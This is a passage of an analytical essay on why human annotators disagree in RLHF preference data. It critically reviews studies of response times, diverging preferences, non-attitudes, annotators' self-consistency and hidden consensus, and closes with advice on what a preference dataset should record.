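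Another problem is that some people choose more carefully than others. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold, and they prove that if thresholds differ, their basic estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the population. A few people who click almost at once could therefore set the threshold for everybody. If their threshold were 0.1 and everyone else's were 1, the formula would give most of the careful people's votes almost no weight. The researchers suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as each type of task, but this doesn't help if the same group contains both hasty and careful people.

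A choice may also be slow because the question is difficult. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how long a person should keep thinking when she also wants to save time. The standard model, with its fixed threshold, describes someone who already knows the size of the utility gap and only needs to learn which option is better. If her evidence is still balanced after a long time, she treats this as bad luck and continues as if she had just started.

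Real people rarely know the size of the gap in advance. Someone who is still undecided after a long time can reasonably conclude that the options are nearly equal and that more thought is not worth the time. Her threshold should therefore fall as time passes, so her late choices rest on weaker evidence and are less often correct. Slow choices were indeed less accurate in many experiments, which the fixed threshold cannot explain, though the pattern can reverse when experimenters reward speed.

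How long a person should think also depends on what she expects to learn. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which two apartments differ in utility by the same amount as two lunches. People should spend longer on the apartments, because apartments vary more in value and so there is more to learn. Someone who loses little by taking longer should also choose more slowly, and more accurately, than someone who loses a lot. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) similarly warns that response time alone may be an unreliable measure of a problem's complexity.

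This could seriously distort reward learning. Suppose one annotator spends ten minutes with a calculator and finds the mistake in B's figures, while another glances at them, is impressed and chooses B in 20 seconds. A method that treats speed as strength of preference would give more weight to the second vote, even though the first annotator checked the figures and may care far more about the difference.

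## What studies of annotator disagreement find

Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers agree 76 percent of the time on summaries and 73 percent of the time on answers to general instructions, according to figures cited by Shen and colleagues. Many different patterns of disagreement could produce such rates. Two people would agree 73 percent of the time if every comparison split annotators 84 to 16, but also if annotators were unanimous on 46 percent of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

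An agreement rate also doesn't show whether people would give the same answer tomorrow. Stable disagreement is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts herself. If both rates are 27 percent, stable disagreement is zero. If two people disagree 27 percent of the time but never contradict themselves, it is 0.54, and all their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

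### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They counted 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 as disputed, meaning that annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference.

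The researchers drew up a list of causes by reading 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
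| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| A refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. In one example, annotators disagreed over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53.

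The researchers selected pairs in a way that favours this conclusion. They left out disagreements in which everyone called the answers tied or had only a slight preference, which are the ones most likely to come from indifference. They also had to infer the causes from the text, which showed how two answers differed but not why someone had chosen one of them. If 50 annotators chose the short mortgage answer and 50 chose the long one with the wrong figures, a researcher who did not check the arithmetic would probably attribute the disagreement to length. And without repeated judgements, the researchers could not tell whether someone who chose the longer necklace answer would have chosen the shorter one the next day.

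### Reward models take sides

In theory, a reward model should give two answers equal rewards when annotators are evenly split between them, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often strongly favour one. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's scores, combined across annotators. On new pairs, the average gap between the two answers' rewards was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for a tie.

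A small reward gap between two options is a poor sign that people disagree about them. With Bradley-Terry models, choosing the pair with the smaller gap distinguished a strongly disputed pair from an agreed one only 44 to 49 percent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. This was true even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's.

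This is consistent with the log-odds formula, which applies to whatever comparisons the network treats as alike. If the network cannot predict from the text which pairs people will disagree on, it cannot give those pairs smaller gaps. The gap may also partly reflect how different the two answers look, and they probably look very different when some people strongly prefer one and others strongly prefer the other.

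The researchers did somewhat better with a model that gives each answer a range of scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. They trained theirs on every annotator's full reply, including ties and the strength of each preference. It identified the disputed pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. It is still too unreliable for a company to use in deciding which votes to treat as disagreement.

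Language models that judge other models' answers have the same weakness. In MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73 percent of the pairs they agreed on. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. A model that asks users what they want when tastes are divided could therefore do worse on a benchmark with this kind of judge.

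### The same greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100

An annotator sometimes gives different answers to the same question. In the ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the responses used in RLHF are not preferences. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no opinion and were only being cooperative.

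Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two existing datasets that used rating scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

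In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were all identical. The researchers sorted these into four classes:

| Class | Pairs | Example | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated 10, 50 and 100 | The annotator had no opinion to report |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | The reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other |
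| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | The annotator misread the reply or misunderstood the task |
| Unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | The annotator had a real view that was still forming |

A constructed preference resembles indecisiveness, since the person has not decided how to weigh balance against frankness. A non-attitude is harder to classify. An annotator who does not care how a chatbot says hello may be indifferent between most greetings, and her ratings may vary because she has to give a number. If so, the reward model should learn that those greetings are equally good, rather than learn nothing from her ratings.

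Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms. Three of the prompt pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7 percent of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers call this a constructed preference, but the annotator may not have known what boron does in a reactor. The first wording also averaged 15 points higher, so collecting more ratings of either version would not remove the difference.

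### How many contradictions are real

The 19.9 and 35.7 percent figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different ratings because the replies differed. In a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, the inconsistency rate rose to 54.9 percent, but it was almost the same whether the prompts had to be identical or only loosely similar. This suggests that the ratings differed mainly because of something other than the prompts, such as the replies.

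Four of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms differed in ways that should affect a harm rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other also asked about the cat's injuries and decline. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. A stricter count, which includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and more than 15 points in the wrong direction, gives 78 contradictions in 673 pairs, or 11.6 percent.

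Non-attitudes made up 57 percent of the contradictions studied, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 identical pairs because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, which left out every case in which someone rated the same reply consistently. These 25 non-attitudes amount to less than 4 percent of the 683 similar pairs in PRISM, and the person who rated the greeting three times could account for three of them.

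The classes also depend on the researchers' judgement. To classify a contradiction, they considered what kind of content it concerned and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. All 18 contradictions about generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers took this as evidence that the classes were meaningful, but it follows largely from how they defined them. One annotator gave the same accurate explanation of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, scores of 89 and 15. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but she may have misread the reply or moved the slider the wrong way. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently and that they could not observe what annotators were thinking.

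### Consistent raters and harsh raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm ratings. They gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The researchers used language models to sort prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. The inconsistency score compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much random selections of that person's ratings vary. It does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about animal cruelty between 90 and 100, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 because some are much more graphic. If their ratings vary equally across the whole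 dataset, the second annotator gets the higher inconsistency score, even if she would give the same ratings again tomorrow.

This could explain the link with harshness even if everyone's opinions are stable. Someone who considers every prompt about cruelty unacceptable will give high and uniform ratings, while someone who objects only to the worst will give lower and more varied ones. Filtering by this score would then remove lenient annotators and make the verdicts harsher. Some verdicts also change whenever a company uses fewer annotators. In simulations with groups of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the researchers drew annotators only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

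Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. Better labels can help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human checking and automatic selection to choose 26 million comparisons from 40 million. Reward models trained on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss beat earlier open models on seven benchmarks. But their annotators had to look up facts and check whether code worked, which corrects guesses. Removing people whose ratings vary is a different remedy, and it could exclude those who draw the finest distinctions.

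### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four classes need different treatment. They would exclude non-attitudes, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, fix the form or instructions that produce artefacts, and train only on genuine preferences. One objection is that reward learning can already handle inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator her own noise level or letting noise vary by question. The researchers agree that such models could fit the data, but a company could not tell from the noise levels which treatment to use.

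This reply is convincing but limited. The same noise level may explain the votes of an annotator who cannot check the mortgage figures and one who finds both answers equally good, but a calculator would help only the first. The researchers do not reject random utility models altogether. They accept that training on a weak preference for A can be reasonable if someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind.

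They also reply that the noise is biased towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. This argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency score. Even if the bias is real, a model could include a term for each annotator's leniency, but the ratings alone would not be enough to determine whether that term represents an error or a value.

A simpler explanation of the inconsistency is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that it depended on wording and content. But someone can pass a few checks and still misread a reply later. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency scores, so the researchers found no easy way to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

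### Showing annotators the same answers again

Few studies have asked people to repeat real comparisons of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest with ten participants. The researchers used a language model to choose pairs of answers that differed substantially. Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent), and they were more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones.

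Comparing this 68 percent with the usual 73 percent agreement between different people does not establish that nearly all disagreement is wavering. The main problem is that each participant judged answers to her own past questions and nobody else judged the same pairs, so the study cannot show how much two people would have disagreed about them. Some of the 24 mismatches may also have been moves to a tie, not reversals. The sample is also small, and even if all 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points in either direction.

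Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other on the same material. Eight annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were overall, in meaning and in form, on a five-point scale. Later in the session, each annotator rated three of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order. On each of the three dimensions, all 24 repeated ratings were within one point of the original, and between 16 and 19 matched exactly. Ratings by two different people were within one point only 78 to 84 percent of the time. The annotators therefore seem to have had stable differences in how they judged similarity. However, they may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, and the result may not carry over from similarity to preference.

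A person's consistency can therefore vary from task to task, as in the laboratory, where people mostly changed their minds about hard choices. A company cannot assume that a self-agreement rate from someone else's dataset applies to its own.

### Asking people for their reasons

A repeated answer does not show whether someone has a considered view or keeps making the same mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by asking for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label and could give more than one label if they thought several were justified.

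At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for an item, including her own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

One item stated that a newspaper's price for preprinted inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. Annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. In the first round, one annotator answered that it followed, another that the text contradicted it, and two that the text left the question open. In the second round, the first two annotators rejected their own explanations, a change of mind that a majority vote could not have revealed.

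Annotators rejected 11 percent of their own explanations, and 37.6 percent of items contained at least one label that counted as an error. Removing those explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. But much of the variation remained after annotators reviewed their own work, with the average number of different labels per item falling only from 1.8 to 1.5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection that people had already disagreed about.

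The method separates the labels people stand by from those they withdraw, which is close to the distinction between preference and noise. However, an annotator may withdraw a sensible label because the other explanations persuade her, or keep a wrong one because she still cannot see the mistake. For example, someone impressed by the worked figures in the mortgage answer would probably defend her choice a month later. Explanations may also reveal less about taste than about logic, since people can like an answer without knowing why.

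The two-round process is also slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or around 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Existing programs for finding label errors did much worse than people at identifying the labels that annotators later withdrew. GPT-4 did better than those programs but still worse than people. The programs' poor results are another reason to distrust the high estimates of label noise that such programs give for public preference datasets.

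*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to show that a second round of judgements from the same people lets researchers estimate how difficult each item is separately from how annotators consistently differ.

### More than one acceptable answer

Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide that they would have accepted several. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept all or none. In the researchers' example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

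People accepted more than one answer in 70 percent of judgements, and at least two answers had majority support for 79 percent of prompts. A reward model trained only on which answer won would rate the others as worse, even when most people had accepted them. Chua and colleagues call this hidden consensus, and argue that the discarded answers often reflect legitimate cultural or historical views.

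The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won majority support 72 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The figure could therefore arise even if participants had no shared view about which answers are good. Their written explanations are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, two of the three participants accepted an answer because it balanced moral principle against career obligations, although the researchers' winner-takes-all rule would have discarded it.

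People may also accept two answers without being indifferent between them. A buyer may find both mortgage answers acceptable and still much prefer the one with worked figures. But asking annotators which answers they accept is useful alongside a forced choice. If 30 percent of annotators vote for B and nearly all of them also accept A, a company can give everyone A without doing much harm. If those who voted for B find A unacceptable, the company should look for a third answer or let users choose.

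### What a dataset needs to record

Most preference datasets lack the information to separate these causes. Until Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were available only with annotators' judgements combined, and HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because annotators in more widely used datasets rarely see the same item twice.

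A company that wants to know why its annotators disagree would need to collect several kinds of information:

| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Every vote, with an anonymous code for the annotator | Groups with different tastes from a population that wavers |
| Some repeated comparisons, unannounced and days apart | Wavering from lasting differences between people |
| Separate replies for "equally good", "cannot tell" and "cannot weigh them against each other" | Indifference, lack of knowledge and indecisiveness |
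| The order of the answers and the exact wording of the question | Preferences from habits and effects of presentation |
| Reasons for a sample of choices, which annotators review later | Slips from views that people stand by |
| An expert's check of a sample of answers | Differences in taste from mistakes that people make consistently |
| Whether each answer is acceptable on its own | A mild preference from a serious objection |

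Repeating items to check whether annotators agree with themselves can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is only enough to identify someone who answers almost at random. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of self-agreement is 75 percent could easily score anywhere from 55 to 95 percent.

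In that example, only one person judges each item, so the company still could not measure stable disagreement. It could pay a second person to judge 1,000 of the items, for another $500, and draw its 500 repeats from those 1,000. If two people then disagreed on 27 percent of comparisons and people contradicted themselves on 20 percent, stable disagreement would be 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The company would know that some of the disagreement was lasting, but not yet whether it came from taste or from mistakes that some annotators kept making. To find out, it could ask a mortgage adviser to read the comparisons where two people each repeated their own choice and still disagreed.
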